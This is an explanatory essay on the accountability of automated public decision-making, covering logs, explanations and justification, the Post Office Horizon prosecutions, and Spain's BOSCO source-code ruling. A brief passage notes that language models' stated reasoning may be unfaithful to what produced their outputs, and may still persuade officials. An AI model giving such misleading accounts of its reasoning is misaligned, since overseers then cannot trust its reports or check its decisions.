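# What transparency of automated decision-making requires beyond access to logs

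## What a log records and which questions it leaves open

Public authorities use computer systems to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a welfare benefit, which visa applications need a closer look and which households a fraud team should visit. Some of these systems apply rules that programmers copied from a statute. Others calculate a risk score from patterns in past cases, and agencies have recently added language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems commonly keep a log, an automatic record of their inputs, outputs, times, versions and users' actions.

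An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or influences so strongly that the official normally follows its output. A decision can be automated even if a clerk signs the letter, because the clerk may still follow the system in almost every case. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a broader definition, which includes any case in which a human decision-maker relies, even in part, on information supplied by software. The technology need not be advanced. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report from Australia's information commissioner (OAIC), covers everything from simple calculators to machine learning.

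Many people argue that automated decisions are easier to inspect than officials' decisions, because a computer can store every input and repeat the calculation on request, while officials' reasons stay in their heads. If they are right, a claimant, a journalist or a court should be able to find out more about an automated refusal than about a clerk's. Only real disputes can show whether outsiders have managed this, and much depends on what the records contain.

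### An invented benefit claim

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. The benefit office's system takes twelve facts from her form and other databases, including her rent, the size of her household and how often she has moved in the past two years. A statistical model turns the twelve values into a score between 0 and 1, which the office reads as the risk that the claim contains fraud or error. Her score is 0.71, above the threshold of 0.65 that the office has set, so the system flags the claim. Eleven seconds later, an officer clicks "refer for investigation". Her payments stop while the investigation runs. The log records the time, the version of the model, the twelve values, the score, the threshold and the click.

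Anyone who looks into this case will first want to know what happened, and the log is very useful for that. An investigator can put the events in order and compare the twelve values with the woman's own papers. If her rent is 950 a month and the log has 9,500, the investigator will find the mistake within minutes.

Even a detailed log is reliable only if it is complete and nobody has tampered with it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system, but 16% had found problems in the records, such as missing details and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile. Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed information in bulk to meet their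 performance targets and changed it back after the audit. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform and mostly worked outside government, so the percentages are weak evidence about benefit offices in particular.

Even a complete log leaves open why the officer clicked. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, which happens automatically, from active recording, which requires a person to write something down. Capturing the reasons for a user's action normally requires active recording. Eleven seconds suggest that the officer did not read the file, but she may have studied the claim that morning. The EU's AI Act treats logging and human oversight as separate duties, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) points out that a log can support oversight without satisfying the duty to provide it.

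Next comes the matter of what made the score come out at 0.71. An explanation is an account of what made the system produce this output and not another. The log has the numbers that went in and the number that came out, with nothing in between. To fill the space, someone needs the model itself. Say it is a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* into a score:

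score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0.71 corresponds to a *z* of about 0.90, and the threshold of 0.65 to about 0.62, so the claim is 0.28 above the threshold in *z*. If the model adds 0.40 to *z* for three or more changes of address, the same claim without those moves would have had a *z* of 0.50 and a score of 0.62, and no officer would have seen it. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states which change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. A feature attribution would instead divide the score among the twelve inputs. Neither can be produced from the log alone, because the log doesn't contain the model's weights.

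Even without the weights, the office can rerun the same version of the system with the same or altered inputs and compare the outputs. It could enter the twelve values again, confirm the 0.71, then lower the number of moves and watch the score fall. This requires a working copy of that version, and a version number in the log doesn't guarantee that the office kept one. Testing is harder for outsiders. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, describes how investigators can test a closed system by feeding it different inputs, or by studying its outputs where they cannot control the inputs, and he warns that the work is laborious and yields limited information. Claimants can hardly test a benefit system by varying the inputs, because they would have to file claims containing false information.

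Suppose she nevertheless obtains the weights and learns that her moves tipped the balance. To know whether the decision was lawful and correct, she still needs a justification, meaning the legal and factual grounds that make a decision right, whatever process produced it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws a similar distinction between the main factors that led to a decision and the reasons why it is right and just. She may in fact have hidden income, so that an investigation was warranted even though the model picked her out for moving house. Or the explanation may be exact and the decision still unlawful, because the statute doesn't let the office stop payments on suspicion. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise says that feature attributions alone are not a legal or ethical justification.

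A court can end up examining matters far removed from the model. English judges, as Cobbe and colleagues describe the law, mostly leave the merits of a decision alone and ask whether the authority reached it properly. A decision-maker must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant or inaccurate. The official named in law may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. In the benefit case, this means asking whether changes of address have any bearing on the claim, and whether the officer exercised any judgment in her eleven seconds. Legislation can complicate the second question. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel says in its drafting guidance, *Automated decision making* (2025), that a law authorising automated decisions must make a named office-holder ultimately responsible, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own.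 The person legally responsible for a decision may therefore be a department head who never saw the claim.

According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), agencies traditionally compile a file of the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, so that a court can test whether they acted rationally and lawfully. The benefit log contains some of the information the agency considered, but no alternatives or reasons.

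Finally, a single claimant's log entry is almost useless for judging whether the system treats people fairly overall. An auditor needs thousands of entries, the results of the investigations that followed, and an estimate of how much fraud there was among claims that the system never flagged. The log doesn't contain that last figure, because nobody investigated those claims. The auditor also needs a standard of fairness, which data cannot provide. Cobbe and colleagues recall the dispute over an American model for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the model had rated black defendants as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white ones. Its developers answered that among defendants with the same score, black and white people went on to reoffend at broadly the same rate. In practice no model could have met both standards, because they are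 mathematically incompatible. Somebody had to choose between them, and a record of that choice would have been more useful to the public than more log entries.

### Rules, statistical models and language models

How far a log falls short depends on the kind of system that produced it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts government systems by what officials, auditors and citizens can do with them. For inspection, the main distinction is between hand-written rules, statistical models learned from data, and general-purpose language models.

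Decisions are easiest to retrace from a log when the system follows hand-written rules. The benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California work this way, and anyone with the log and the code can in principle retrace a decision step by step. Their failures typically came from rules that programmers had coded wrongly. The log would accurately record the wrong rule being applied, so an inspector has to compare the code with the law. That can be a very large job, because there can be thousands of intersecting rules, more than a person can hold in mind. Legible rules can also have effects that nobody sees in the code. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment. It looks neutral but may exclude women on maternity leave.

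A statistical model's rule is derived from past cases, not written by a programmer, so flaws in those cases can pass into the model. Some of these models are readable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which variables raise the score. Others, such as deep neural networks and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees), are too complex for even experts to read, so they must rely on tests and approximations. Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants was one of these. It had learned from ten years of résumés and marked down those that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports, but there was no single line an auditor could have deleted to stop this. Even a readable model doesn't explain why a variable is linked to an outcome. The weight of 0.40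 in the benefit example shows that people who moved frequently were more common among past fraud cases, but they may have cheated more or investigators may simply have visited them more.

Language models pose a further difficulty because their logs appear to contain an explanation of the output. The log holds the prompt, meaning the instructions and documents that the agency sent to the model, and a fluent reply that may include reasons. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. Nothing guarantees that these explanations are faithful, meaning that they report the factors that actually produced the output. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations can still sound authoritative and persuade officials. An outside company usually trained the model and often runs it, so the agency may be unable to inspect it, or to rerun last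 year's version after the company has withdrawn it.

With large language models, the ordinary records are also harder to keep together. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To find out why, the bank's reviewers need the version of the model that was running, the template that framed the customer's question, the settings that control how varied the answers are, and the approvals behind all of these. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads. For AI agents, which carry out a chain of actions with little supervision, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging each use of a tool along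 with reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. This is sensible, but a list of rejected plans is evidence of how an agent chose only to the extent that it reflects the agent's actual reasoning. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that when several agents share the work, no single log captures the complete decision.

### Sources of opacity and records of the whole process

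In 2016, Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, distinguished between opacity caused by secrecy, by a lack of technical skill, and by the complexity of machine learning. The benefit office could run into all three. It might withhold the weights because the supplier regards them as a trade secret, as happened to an Australian applicant who wanted to know how a system had calculated rental subsidies. It might publish the weights, but the claimant might not know what a logistic regression is. Or it might replace the regression with a neural network that its own engineers cannot interpret. A court order can deal with secrecy and an expert witness can help with the lack of skill, but the only real remedies for complexity are a simpler model or indirect tests.

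Cobbe and colleagues add a source of opacity unrelated to the mathematics, which they call unwitting opacity. It arises when the people in charge do not think to write something down. If no one recorded who chose 0.65 as the threshold, or what they expected to happen at 0.60, neither the log nor the source code will contain that information.

Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability, the principle that an organisation should keep records of the whole process around a system so that others can examine it. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. For the benefit office, commissioning records would include the supplier's contract, an impact assessment and a statement of the problem the model was supposed to solve. Model-building records would cover the choice of the twelve inputs and the origin of the old cases used as examples of fraud.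 Decision-making records would include the log, the manual's instructions for handling a flag, and what happened to the people officers referred. Investigation records would cover earlier audits and what the office disclosed to whom. Cobbe and colleagues insist that decision-making records capture what staff actually do, because practice tends to drift away from the manual. With these records, they argue, a court could test most of what matters in administrative law and would seldom need an explanation of how the model works internally.

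The office should not simply keep everything. An incomplete file can lead investigators to look for the fault in the wrong place, but an enormous one can make the fault hard to find, and it also collects a great deal of private information about people on benefits in one place. De Laat addresses this exposure by specifying what an authority discloses and to whom. He starts from total openness but ends up recommending full transparency only for oversight bodies, partly because public datasets would compromise privacy and public models would help people game the system. This approach relies heavily on the reviewing body, meaning a court, tribunal, ombudsman, auditor or parliament that can demand answers and impose consequences. If that body lacks the skill or the will to read the file, the file does not help the claimant.

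Cobbe and colleagues concede that transparency achieves little without such powers. They also observe that many organisations seem ill-prepared to disclose even what the law already requires. This seriously weakens any scheme of this kind, because the organisation that writes and holds the records is usually the one whose conduct is in dispute.

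## The Post Office Horizon case: records that one side controlled

The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who run local branches under contract, using records that it and its supplier controlled. The records came from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu and introduced from 1999. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing from branches. The Post Office held subpostmasters personally liable for these shortfalls, and hundreds of them faced charges of theft, fraud or false accounting, according to NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. The Post Office chose whom to prosecute, but it treated Horizon's figures as fact, so a wrong figure could be enough to make a subpostmaster a suspect.

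A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. Press accounts of its totals differ slightly. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, that all but 50 to 60 of them were convicted, and that some 236 were sent to prison. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what they suffered. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the government's benefits department, with the Post Office's support, also prosecuted about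 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud. By 30 September 2026, redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### An invented shortfall

A branch's shortfall is the difference between the cash that its records imply and the cash that somebody counts:

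shortfall = opening cash + money taken in − money paid out − cash counted

Suppose a branch opens the week with £8,000, takes in £22,000 and pays out £19,000. There should be £11,000 in the till, and the subpostmaster counts £11,000. But a software fault has stored one customer's £2,500 deposit twice. The system therefore records that the branch took in £24,500, calculates that the till should hold £13,500, and reports a shortfall of £2,500. The subpostmaster counts the money again and still finds £11,000.

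The log lists two deposits of £2,500, a few seconds apart, each with the branch's number and the clerk's user name. If the clerk had instead pocketed £2,500, the system would have expected £11,000, the subpostmaster would have counted £8,500, and the shortfall would have been the same. Rerunning the calculation doesn't help either, because the doubled deposit is still among the inputs and the result is again £2,500.

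Other records could reveal the error. The customer's bank statement would show a single deposit, and the supplier's fault reports might show that other branches had complained of doubled deposits in the same month. A file that contains only the branch's own transactions includes neither record, so a lawyer reading it would have no reason to suspect a fault.

It can be just as hard to establish who made an entry. Suppose the second £2,500 came from an engineer at the supplier, who used remote access (a connection to the branch's accounts from outside) to enter what he thought was a correction. If the software stores his entry under the name of the clerk logged in at the counter, the log will show it as hers. If she denies making it, only a separate record of the engineers' connections could support her, and the supplier holds that record.

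The fault and the correction are invented, but they show when a transaction log is good evidence against the subpostmaster. The log must be complete, and somebody must be able to establish who made each entry. She or her expert must also be able to examine the records behind it, because otherwise she has to take the other side's word that the log is complete and that the entries are attributed correctly.

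### What subpostmasters could find out

For a long time the subpostmasters had little more than the Post Office's word. One of them, Mrs Stubbs, told the High Court that she had never seen the outcome of any investigation into her problems, although the Post Office had promised her MP a full one. An extract in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation* shows that the judge concluded, on the material before him, that the "investigation" consisted of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". He did not accept that this was an investigation in any normal sense of the word.

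Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon had bugs, errors and defects, according to City AM's report on Williams's first volume. Williams also concluded that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. In Burrell's terms, this was mostly opacity through secrecy, because Horizon was accounting software rather than a neural network, and an expert with the right records could have looked for its faults.

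More than 500 subpostmasters sued the Post Office in 2017, and the court held separate trials on their contracts and on the software. The software trial ended with the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), also known as the "Horizon Issues" judgment, on 16 December 2019. The parties had agreed to put the question of bugs, errors and defects in Horizon to the court, among other matters, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), written by the subpostmasters' barristers, reports that the court found numerous problems and ruled for the subpostmasters. It stresses how much had depended on careful evidence from experts and other witnesses. The vocabulary also needed explaining, and the High Court's *Appendix 3 Glossary*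 (2019) expands "AP" as either "Automated Payment" or "Automated Debt Collection".

The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees. A single subpostmaster facing a criminal trial could hardly have mounted such a case. By the time of the judgment, Horizon had been in use for about twenty years.

### The presumption that the computer was working

Subpostmasters who went to trial were also at a disadvantage because criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change this rule, sums it up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise.

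The burden used to fall on the party relying on the computer record. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was inadmissible unless that party could show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at the relevant times, or that any malfunction was not of a kind that affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacement. According to the Law Gazette, it thought that section 69 "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it, and the presumption has applied since 2000.

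In the invented branch, the prosecutor produces the printout with the £2,500 shortfall, and the court presumes that the software was working. The subpostmaster then has to show that it may not have been. If she does, the prosecutor must prove that it was. She needs evidence to raise this doubt, and the best evidence is in the supplier's fault reports. She can ask the judge to order the other side to hand them over, but judges often refuse such requests when computer evidence is in issue, according to the IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), reform proposals that the Ministry of Justice had requested. She may therefore need evidence from the reports themselves to persuade the judge to grant her request.

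An argument published by Computer Weekly attributes the unfairness to unequal access. The party without access to Horizon had to say how it was unreliable, while the Post Office, which had access through Fujitsu, had no matching duty to reveal the system's faults. Critics say this reversed the burden of proof in practice, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme left welfare recipients to disprove their debts.

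It is less certain how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalist's blog, notes that to the author's knowledge nobody quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. The presumption could still have mattered, because if prosecutors don't have to prove that a computer was working, the subject may never come up.

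Still, section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. It would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon was operating properly, but a Fujitsu witness could have assured the court that it was. If the court had accepted this without seeing the fault reports, the result would have been the same. Shifting the burden of proof helps only if the court tests the assurance and the defence can see the evidence behind it.

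### The case for the presumption and the attempts to replace it

The presumption saves courts a lot of work. Fraud prosecutions can involve thousands of digital documents, and computer evidence is also common in rape cases and in driving offences, which come to court in large numbers. Making prosecutors prove that every device worked correctly could slow all of these down, as the UK government pointed out when it announced its review. If Parliament brought back section 69 unchanged, it would also reach much further than it did in 1984, and could cover text messages, email chains and social media posts. Proving that a phone stored a message correctly would usually waste time, because nobody doubts that it did.

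Other countries' experience suggests that a stricter rule for digital evidence is at least workable. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for more than a decade, cited a letter from the minister describing such rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot observed that these countries' criminal courts still functioned, but he gave no figures for what the rules cost or how often they catch a faulty system.

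In its call for evidence, the government seeks a compromise by separating evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely records. A new rule would cover accounting programs such as Horizon and automated fraud detection, but not messages, photographs or data extracted from mobile phones. The distinction is sensible, though not always easy to apply. The government counts breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, but a breathalyser converts a physical measurement into a number, and a fault could make that number wrong.

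Probable Futures, in a submission to the review, proposes three tiers of scrutiny instead: complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. The proposal takes account of transparency and regulatory oversight as well as complexity. Complexity alone would be a poor guide, since Horizon did ordinary bookkeeping, but Horizon would have done badly on transparency.

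Ministers were slow to take up the subject. According to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022), the government still had no plans to review the presumption in May 2022, more than two years after the *Bates* judgment, because it applied so widely and a defendant could rebut it. The call for evidence followed in January 2025 and closed that April. In September 2026, according to its web page, a summary of the responses was still to come "in due course". By then the Starmer government, which had launched the review, was out of office.

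Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law faster. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed requiring prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that the hardware and software they relied on was reliable, as Parallel Parliament records. In March she proposed a more flexible version, Amendment 21, which would have abolished the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. Such evidence would have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give the other side a reasonable opportunity to challenge it.

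This would have spared the courts from proving the obvious, but unchallenged evidence would still have been admitted, and a defendant who couldn't afford an expert might not have known there was anything to challenge. Much would therefore have depended on what the rules required the prosecutor to disclose in advance.

Lord Keen, a Conservative, said the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". Another speaker warned that the presumption would breed distrust at a time when AI systems produce plausible falsehoods. Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot had met the minister and got the impression that she wanted to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, rather than through legislation.

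It is doubtful that those rules would be enough. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, agreed in June 2026 that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the committee might well take the same view of it. Rules could still require prosecutors to give notice of computer evidence or identify the system that produced it. The committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), contain no item on computer evidence.

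The inquiry has also taken longer than its chair expected. Its first volume covered the victims' suffering and their compensation. The other five will cover Horizon's history from the beginning, and Williams (2026) explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish them together because the events are closely linked. In July 2026 he was still "some months away" from finishing, partly because he must first warn the people he intends to criticise and consider their replies. In October 2026 the government announced a separate independent investigation into the software that branches had used before Horizon. The police are waiting for Williams's complete report before they recommend any charges to prosecutors, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

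## The BOSCO case: a right to the source code of a Spanish benefit program

The subpostmasters needed records that would show whether Horizon's figures were right. In Spain, the dispute was over access to a program's source code, the text in which programmers write its instructions. Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, spent seven years asking for the source code of BOSCO, which checks whether a household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that Civio was entitled to see it. The judgment, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), also describes the discount and how BOSCO works.

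Most households that qualify for the discount, known as the *bono social*, do so because their income is below a limit. The limit depends on the size of the household and can be higher if, for example, a member is disabled or a victim of gender violence. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families, people on the minimum state pension for retirement or permanent incapacity, and recipients of the minimum living income, a Spanish anti-poverty benefit. According to the judgment, the discount is 35%, or 50% for "severely vulnerable" households, which have to meet lower income limits.

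A household applies to its electricity supplier, which enters the household's details into BOSCO on a ministry website. BOSCO, which is connected to tax and social security databases, checks whether the applicant meets the conditions. It returns a yes, a no, or a notice that it could not carry out the check, and it gives no reasons for a yes or a no. The supplier cannot see some of the personal data behind the result, but must follow the result and pass it on.

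The government's lawyers described BOSCO as a tool that suppliers use to check the legal requirements. The court accepted that BOSCO was a tool, but found that it automatically determines whether a consumer is entitled to the discount. In November 2024, Spain's data protection agency had similarly classified BOSCO's output as an automated individual decision under European data protection law.

### Errors that Civio found without the code

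Civio runs an online calculator that people can use to check whether they meet the legal conditions. BOSCO had refused some people who were eligible according to the calculator. Comparing the two is a test by independent reimplementation, in which someone writes a second program from the same law and checks whether the results agree. A disagreement suggests a fault in one of the programs but does not show which. The two may also have used different facts, because the calculator relies on what people type in, while BOSCO uses official databases.

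Documents from the ministry could help locate the fault. In September 2018, Civio asked for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would show how the program worked. Civio eventually received two documents. The "functional analysis" described what the program did and how. The "test cases" listed the situations an applicant might be in and how the program would respond to each.

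Civio told the Tribunal Supremo it had found that BOSCO wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Under the regulations quoted in the judgment, household members normally have to consent before the supplier can process an application. But large families qualify whatever their income, so the ministerial order applies the checking procedure to them only if they seek the higher discount. A program that demands consent from every large family adds a condition that is not in the law, and a family that fails to return the form could lose its discount.

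The judgment does not say which step in the program caused the widows' refusals. An invented case can show how such an error might arise. Suppose a retired woman receives the minimum pension, which comes to €13,000 a year, and the income limit for her household is €12,500. She qualifies because of her pension, so her income should not matter. The legal rule and a faulty programmed rule might look like this:

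| Legal rule | Programmed rule |
|---|---|
| Grant the discount if | Grant the discount if |
| income is within the limit, OR | income is within the limit, OR |
| the household is a large family, OR | the household is a large family, OR |
| the applicant receives the minimum living income, OR | the applicant receives the minimum living income, OR |
| the applicant receives the minimum pension | the applicant receives the minimum pension AND income is within the limit |

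The last line of the programmed rule changes nothing, because anyone whose income is within the limit already qualifies under the first line. The programmer has in effect deleted the route for pensioners, so the program refuses the woman.

A widow could run into the opposite error. The judgment lists retirement and permanent incapacity pensions as qualifying regardless of income, but not widow's pensions. She can still qualify if her income is low enough. But if the program identifies her as a pensioner, finds that her pension is not on the list and stops there, it will never check her income, and she will get the same unexplained refusal as the other woman.

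Errors like these are easy to miss in testing. The four yes-or-no conditions in the table can combine in 16 ways, and the two rules disagree in only one of them: a minimum pensioner whose income is over the limit, who has no large family and who does not receive the minimum living income. If the test cases leave out that combination, the program passes every test. The real regulations also list six special circumstances that can raise the income limit. These bring the total to ten yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 1,024 ways, not counting differences in household size. Writing that many test cases by hand would be tedious, but a computer could run BOSCO's rule and an independent version of the law through all of them and list the disagreements.

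The two documents could reveal a misreading of the law, but not a mistake in the code. If the functional analysis requires minimum pensioners to pass the income test as well, the officials who wrote it misread the law, and Civio can prove this without seeing the code. But if the functional analysis is correct and the programmer typed AND instead of OR, an outsider could find the mistake only by reading the code or testing the running program, which only suppliers could use. The judge who first heard Civio's case overlooked this possibility. He held that the documents showed how BOSCO worked and whether it worked correctly, and he dismissed the alleged errors as unfounded.

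### Seven years of objections

The ministry did not answer Civio's request, which counted as a refusal, so Civio complained to Spain's transparency council. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, because it was neither "content" nor a "document". It also argued that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, and that others could use the code to copy the program. In February 2019, the council rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it. The council ordered the ministry to release the documentation but let it withhold the code as intellectual property.

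Civio took the case to court, where the ministry presented more detailed evidence about security. The official in charge of the unit that ran BOSCO warned that an attacker who studied the code might find a zero-day vulnerability, a previously undiscovered flaw, and use it before it could be fixed. The attacker might then see records of applicants' incomes and disabilities, or learn which of them were victims of gender violence. The official also suggested that an intruder could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre, a state cybersecurity body, said revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

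This evidence persuaded two courts. The first dismissed Civio's claim in December 2021, and the National High Court dismissed Civio's appeal in April 2024. Both courts also thought that people could protect their rights without the code, because someone BOSCO refuses can challenge the refusal, and the challenge depends on whether she meets the conditions in the regulations. The government's lawyers repeated the point before the Tribunal Supremo, arguing that she would have to prove that she qualified, not that the program had malfunctioned.

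This is a good argument when someone does challenge a refusal. The retired woman in the example needs her pension statement and a copy of the regulations, and BOSCO's code would add little. But she must first suspect a mistake, and a refusal without reasons gives her no cause to. Many people in her position would probably assume the computer was right. Even if she wins, the program will keep refusing others like her until somebody finds the fault.

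As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. The ministry could then have withheld the parts that handle logins and connections to other databases, which might have met much of the security objection. The government's lawyers replied that the risks applied to the whole program and that Civio had not identified any part that was safe to release, which would have been hard to do without having seen the code. Civio argued that the law required the administration to show why partial disclosure was impossible.

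By the time the case reached the Tribunal Supremo, the transparency council had changed its position on access to algorithms in other cases. It withdrew from the proceedings, leaving only the government opposed to disclosure.

### How the Supreme Court weighed the objections

Civio's most ambitious argument was that BOSCO's code was itself a kind of official text, because it translates the regulations into a programming language and that translation determines the outcome of each application. Spanish law gives no copyright in regulations or official acts, so on this view there could be none in the code. The Tribunal Supremo held instead that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program and that copyright protected its code, as Civio had already conceded at the hearing.

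Spain's transparency law allows authorities to limit access to protect interests such as intellectual property and public security, but any limit must be justified and proportionate in the particular case. Copyright alone therefore did not decide the case, and the court had to compare the likely harm of disclosure with its value.

The court gave great weight to the public interest in the code. BOSCO decides automatically whether vulnerable people get help, without giving reasons. Spanish authorities must give reasons for many of their decisions, and the court held that this duty extends to automated ones. When a program decides, it said, the reasoning lies in the parameters that shape the code. The court also noted that no independent authority existed to check that such programs worked properly. Apart from lawsuits, effective scrutiny therefore depended on access to the algorithm or its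 code.

The court's remark about reasons is more convincing for BOSCO than it would be for many other systems. When a program follows hand-written rules, the condition that an applicant failed explains the refusal and is also its supposed legal ground. A reader can check whether the regulations contain that ground. If they do and the data are right, the explanation also justifies the refusal.

The court found that disclosing the source code would do little harm to the government's intellectual property. Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the administration had created BOSCO because the electricity rules required it, and was not selling it in competition with anyone. If officials still feared misuse, they could make Civio sign an undertaking, forbid it to pass the code on or impose a duty of confidentiality.

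The security argument was harder to dismiss. The Tribunal Supremo could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosure carried some risk, but it disagreed that this justified withholding the code. The Cryptologic Centre's warning applied to every program, and if a general warning were enough, nobody could ever obtain source code from a Spanish authority. The law also required the lower courts to weigh the risk against the public interest, and they had not done so. The Tribunal Supremo added that the code contained no applicants' personal data. An outsider could get at those data only by breaking into the system, a risk that designers can usually foresee and protect against.

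The court added that openness can improve security. An agency that expects outsiders to read its code has a reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers may find flaws that its own staff missed. The court cited Radar COVID, a Spanish contact-tracing app whose code the government had published during the pandemic, and a 2024 EU regulation that describes open-source code as a way to allow independent audits.

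This is plausible, but the court presented it only as a possibility, as hypothetical as the danger. Radar COVID shows that the government was willing to publish the code of a sensitive application. It is weaker evidence about BOSCO, which is connected to tax and social security records that an intruder might want more. The court's two answers are also in some tension, because a duty of confidentiality would protect the government's copyright but shut out most of the independent readers who are supposed to make the program safer. Civio could still compare the code with the law under those terms.

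De Laat's worry about people gaming the system applies less to BOSCO, because the conditions are already public in the regulations and an applicant can't get around them by learning how a programmer coded them. Spain also couldn't have followed his advice to show the code only to an oversight body, because it had no independent one for such programs. The transparency law gives everyone a right to request information without giving a reason, but the court counted Civio's role as a public watchdog in its favour.

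Civio reads the ruling broadly in *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, saying that any public algorithm that affects people's rights must be transparent. The Tribunal Supremo did set out a general principle of algorithmic transparency, but it said only that this *may* require access to source code, and it based its decision on the circumstances of the case. If a company had written BOSCO and sold it to several governments, the company's copyright or trade secrets might have weighed more heavily. If BOSCO were a learned model, its code would reveal little about how it treats a particular case.

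### What the code can and cannot settle

Despite the judgment, Civio was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025 and planned to spend part of 2026 enforcing the ruling. It is unclear whether the ministry has handed the code over since. Such delays are common in Spain, according to Civio. It found that between 2015 and March 2025, central government failed to comply with 324 transparency rulings, and regional and local authorities with 942.

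If Civio gets the code, it should be able to tell whether BOSCO's rules match the regulations. It could look for the line that handles minimum pensions, or test the whole rule against its own version of the law. Civio reports that the court recognised the "multiplier effect" of such errors, since a faulty program can deny an entitlement to thousands of people in the same position, while an official's mistake on a form harms one.

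Civio would also need the code that was in use when it made its request in 2018, because the rules have changed since. The minimum living income, which now qualifies a household for the discount, was only introduced in 2020. Today's code might treat widows correctly and so not show why BOSCO refused them in 2018. To show that, the ministry would have to provide the old version and a log of when it was running.

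Correct code still gives wrong answers when the data are wrong. If a tax record wrongly lists €18,000 of income for the retired woman's neighbour, BOSCO may apply the income limit correctly and still refuse him. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the error. The neighbour would need to see the income figure that BOSCO used, which may be among the data his supplier can't see.

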